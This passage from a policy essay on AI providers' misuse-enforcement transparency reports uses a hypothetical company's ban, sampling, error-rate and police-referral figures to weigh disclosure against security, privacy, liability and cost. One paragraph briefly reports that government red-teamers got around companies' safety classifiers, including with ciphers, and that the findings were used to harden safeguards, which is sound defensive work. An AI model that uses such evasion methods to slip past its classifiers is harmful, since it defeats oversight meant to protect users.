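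Of this half-year's 65 referrals, six led to an arrest or charge and 18 to police contact without a charge. The police took no action on 11, and Example AI doesn't know what happened in the other 30.

The next table divides this half-year's bans for harmful use by main reason and by the region where the account appeared to be.

| | Americas | Europe | Asia-Pacific | Africa and Middle East | Total |
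| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and spam | 24,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 | 8,000 | 70,000 |
| Cyberattacks | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Child safety | 3,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Threats and violence | 1,600 | 700 | 600 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Other harmful use | 4,900 | 2,800 | 2,900 | 400 | 11,000 |
| All bans for harmful use | 38,000 | 23,000 | 37,000 | 10,000 | 108,000 |
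| Active accounts | 9 million | 6 million | 7 million | 2 million | 24 million |
| Bans per 1,000 active accounts | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The report ends with a log of changes:

- First day of the half-year: a new classifier replaced the old one. The old classifier would have flagged 62 of the 150 violations in this half-year's sample.
- Third month: "scams" became "fraud and spam". The category covers the same behaviour as before.
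- Next half-year: the usage policy will also prohibit networks of fake news sites. The next report will give totals with and without this rule.

Patreon's report includes an entry like the second one. In it, Patreon explains that it renamed a category in March 2026 but kept the old name in the report because the report covers 2025.

### Did misuse rise?

Example AI banned 80% more accounts for harmful use than in the previous half-year. The report contains enough information to explain the increase:

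- The number of accounts grew by a factor of 1.2.
- The share of conversations that broke the rules did not change in the sample.
- The share of violations that the system flagged grew by a factor of 1.5.
- The share of accounts with a confirmed violation that the company banned stayed at 30%.

Multiplying 1.2 by 1.5 gives 1.8, which accounts for the whole increase because conversations per account and confirmed violations per offending account also stayed the same.

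The same number of bans could instead have resulted from misuse rising by half with no improvement in detection, as the second column below shows.

| | Better detection | More misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans for harmful use | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| Violations per 100,000 sampled conversations | 150 | 225 |
| Sampled violations that the system had flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share flagged | 60% | 40% |

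A reader can distinguish these cases using the random sample, because its size and selection don't depend on the classifier. The bans and the number of accounts wouldn't be enough on their own.

With only 150 violations in each half-year's sample, misuse could have fallen by about a fifth or risen by about a quarter without the samples clearly showing it. But it is very unlikely to have risen by half, the increase needed to explain the bans if detection had not improved.

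Detection can also appear to improve because users become less careful. To check for this, the log includes the test of the old classifier on the new sample. The old classifier would have caught 62 violations, almost the same as the 60 it caught before, so the improvement came from the new classifier and not from more obvious misuse.

The new classifier seems to have made bans less accurate. The share of mistakes in the random sample of bans rose from 4% to 6%, which suggests that the number of people wrongly banned rose from about 2,400 to 6,500. Successful appeals rose only from 300 to 540, and the share of appeals that succeeded stayed at 10%. If Example AI published only its appeals data, it would appear as accurate as before.

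Two other figures are less informative. The fall from 54 to 45 cases in which the model gave prohibited help could easily be due to chance. The rate for weapons development, "below 0.003%", could still mean nearly 36,000 of 1.2 billion conversations.

### Attackers, privacy and trade secrets

One objection is that detailed reports could help attackers. If Example AI announced that it caught 80% of malware requests in English and 15% in Swahili, some attackers would start writing in Swahili. An overall figure of 60% would be much less useful to them, since they couldn't learn from it how to avoid being caught.

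Some evidence suggests that companies can discuss security without revealing much sensitive information. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe that this level of detail reduces security little, if at all. However, preventing theft is a different problem from detecting misuse, and a general description reveals less than a table of weak points.

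Sharing a system's weak points privately can make it safer. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including ciphers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold some small numbers. A report of one ban for child abuse in a small country could identify someone whose arrest was in the local news. Worldwide totals and error rates don't carry this risk.

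Companies' appeals to trade secrets are often too broad. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the index's 100 indicators, saying it was withholding proprietary information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific, saying that figures on computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially when combined with other technical details.

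Google's argument about competitors is reasonable for computing power, but it doesn't apply to the share of bans that were mistakes. A competitor can't build a better model by learning that Example AI wrongly banned 6% of a sample. Wan and colleagues report that Google gave a different reason for not answering some questions about how people get and use its models, which was that the answers were complex to measure. That difficulty is a reason to publish a range and explain the method.

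Usage figures are more commercially sensitive. A competitor could use the number of active accounts in each country to decide where to advertise, and monthly figures could reveal that growth had stalled before the company told investors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the AI market is too concentrated, so consumers and the market as a whole would benefit from disclosure even if individual companies did not. This is a good argument for legally requiring every company to publish these figures, but it gives a single company little reason to publish before the others do.

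### Lawsuits and costs

A company that publishes its failures may give evidence to people who want to sue it. If Example AI's report showed that it had missed 40% of violations, a victim's lawyer could quote that figure. Wan and colleagues suggest that this legal risk partly explains why companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities.

The lawyer might be able to obtain the same information through the court, but only if the company had measured it. The worst effect of liability may therefore be that companies choose not to measure how often they fail. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving good-faith estimates some legal protection. For example, they could stop courts from treating a published miss rate as sufficient proof of negligence, while still letting victims sue over what the company did in their own case.

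The cost of measurement is easier to estimate. Suppose reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 100,000 sampled conversations and 15 minutes on each of the 2,000 sampled bans. That comes to about 3,800 hours, or $190,000 per half-year at $50 an hour. Engineers would also have to build and maintain the system, and expert reviewers would cost more. This is a very small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but a start-up with $2 million in annual revenue would spend almost a fifth of it on reviewers.

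A small company needs as large a sample as a big one to get the same precision, but it could accept less. A sample of 10,000 conversations would take a tenth of the time and might contain 15 violations, which gives a range of about 0.08% to 0.25%. That range would rule out a misuse rate of 1%, but it is too wide to detect a 50% increase.

The transparency index offers some evidence that small companies can be open. Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies that wrote their own reports had four weeks, with up to two more on request. However, the index mostly covers facts and documents that a company already has, so it is weak evidence that a small company has the resources to sample conversations twice a year.

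Bommasani and colleagues note that social media companies need substantial internal systems to produce their reports, and that some critics think the money would be better spent on reducing harm. Some of the work would also reduce harm, since a company that finds out why 6% of its bans are wrong can correct its classifier as well as publish the number. Review work can also be traumatic, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the industry underpays the people who do it.

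### Honest reporters and bad incentives

A company that publishes more can look worse than one that publishes nothing. Amazon's million NCMEC reports about its training data made it look worse than a company that hadn't searched its data and so had nothing to report.

Common definitions would help. CDT (2025), a US digital-rights group, complains that direct comparisons are difficult because companies use different technical methods to assess the same risk. Bommasani and colleagues' template would also help, because a company that refused to give an error rate would leave a visible blank next to its competitors' numbers.

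But voluntary reporting probably won't last if it mainly brings bad publicity. OpenAI's 2024 answer to the index described how it warned, suspended and banned users, according to Wan and colleagues, but its 2025 answer was much shorter. CDT warns that companies may abandon their commitments when their business incentives change, and cites a report that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish reports for all significant new models. Bommasani and colleagues also describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting by major social media platforms since 2021.

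A disclosure law that applied to all large providers would remove the disadvantage of going first. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that companies in the United States can challenge such laws under the First Amendment, as xAI has done with California's law on training data. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in that case arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. If courts agree, a duty to publish error rates would be much easier to defend.

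Any published figure also gives a company a reason to change its behaviour to improve the figure. The company could search less for violations if journalists treat confirmed ones as a sign of a dangerous product, or ban more people on weaker evidence if politicians treat bans as a sign of responsibility.

Publishing several figures together makes both tricks easier to notice. Suppose Example AI raised its classifier's threshold until the classifier caught half as many violations. Bans would fall from 108,000 to about 54,000, and the company could announce that they had halved. But the random sample would still contain about 150 violations, and the share the classifier had flagged would fall from 60% to 30%. If the company instead banned people carelessly, a larger share of the sampled bans would be mistakes.

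Example AI could still cheat by telling its reviewers to label fewer cases as violations. To detect this, an auditor could mix several hundred old cases into each new sample without telling the reviewers. If reviewers labeled 300 of these old cases as violations last year but only 200 now, they would be applying a looser standard, even if the written definition had not changed.

### Ways to limit the harm

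Companies can reduce some of these risks by delaying publication. They could describe a new attack method after fixing the weakness, or a police case after the investigation ends. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that developers give sensitive facts about internal models to auditors and regulators first, then publish them after a short delay. Totals and error rates rarely need much delay, and they become less useful with age. A report published a year late might describe classifiers that the company had already replaced.

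Minimum group sizes protect people in small groups, but hiding one number may not be enough. Suppose a report gives a total of 1,240 bans for the five Nordic countries and hides Iceland's figure because it is below ten. If the other four figures add up to 1,237, anyone can work out that Iceland had three. The company would have to hide a second country's figure too, or combine Iceland with a neighbour.

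Rounding also makes this kind of subtraction less reliable and can hide commercially sensitive detail. But companies shouldn't round every figure the same way. Rounding 24,183,206 accounts to 24 million loses very little information. In the earlier example, though, rounding to one decimal place would turn both 0.15% and 0.225% of conversations into 0.2%, hiding a 50% rise in misuse.

Companies can also prepare two versions of a report, one for the public and one for a regulator or auditor. For Example AI, the division might look like this:

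| Subject | Public version | Confidential version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active accounts | Rounded totals by country, with small countries combined | Exact totals |
| Missed violations | One overall rate, with its range | Rates by language, type of misuse and method of evasion |
| Mistaken bans | Rate, sample size and main causes | The sampled cases, with names removed |
| Police referrals | Numbers by country in broad bands, and known outcomes | Exact numbers, agencies and the criteria staff applied |
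| Changes to classifiers | Date and effect on the counts | Technical description and test results |

Giving a confidential version of the report to a regulator would address most concerns about attackers, privacy and trade secrets. But the public would have to trust the regulator to notice if, say, the system missed nearly all misuse in one language. The company would also have to decide which governments should get the confidential version, since some would use details about referrals or methods of evasion against their own critics.

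Liability is harder to limit. Rounding a miss rate from 41% to 40% wouldn't help a company in court, and a confidential report is another document that a lawyer could request. Some damage to a company's reputation is also unavoidable. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing only summaries can't stop regulators from finding a company's practices concerning, and letting regulators judge those practices is partly the purpose of reporting. Producing both a public summary and a confidential report also costs more than producing one version, which adds to the burden on small companies.

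A large provider could start cheaply by adding two figures to its existing totals, the number of active accounts and the share of bans that were mistaken. It already knows the first, which would let readers turn the count of bans into a rate. It could estimate the second by checking 2,000 random bans, which would take about 500 hours, or $25,000 at the wage assumed above. Readers could then tell roughly how many innocent people had lost their accounts. They couldn't tell whether misuse was rising, which requires the larger and more expensive sample of conversations.
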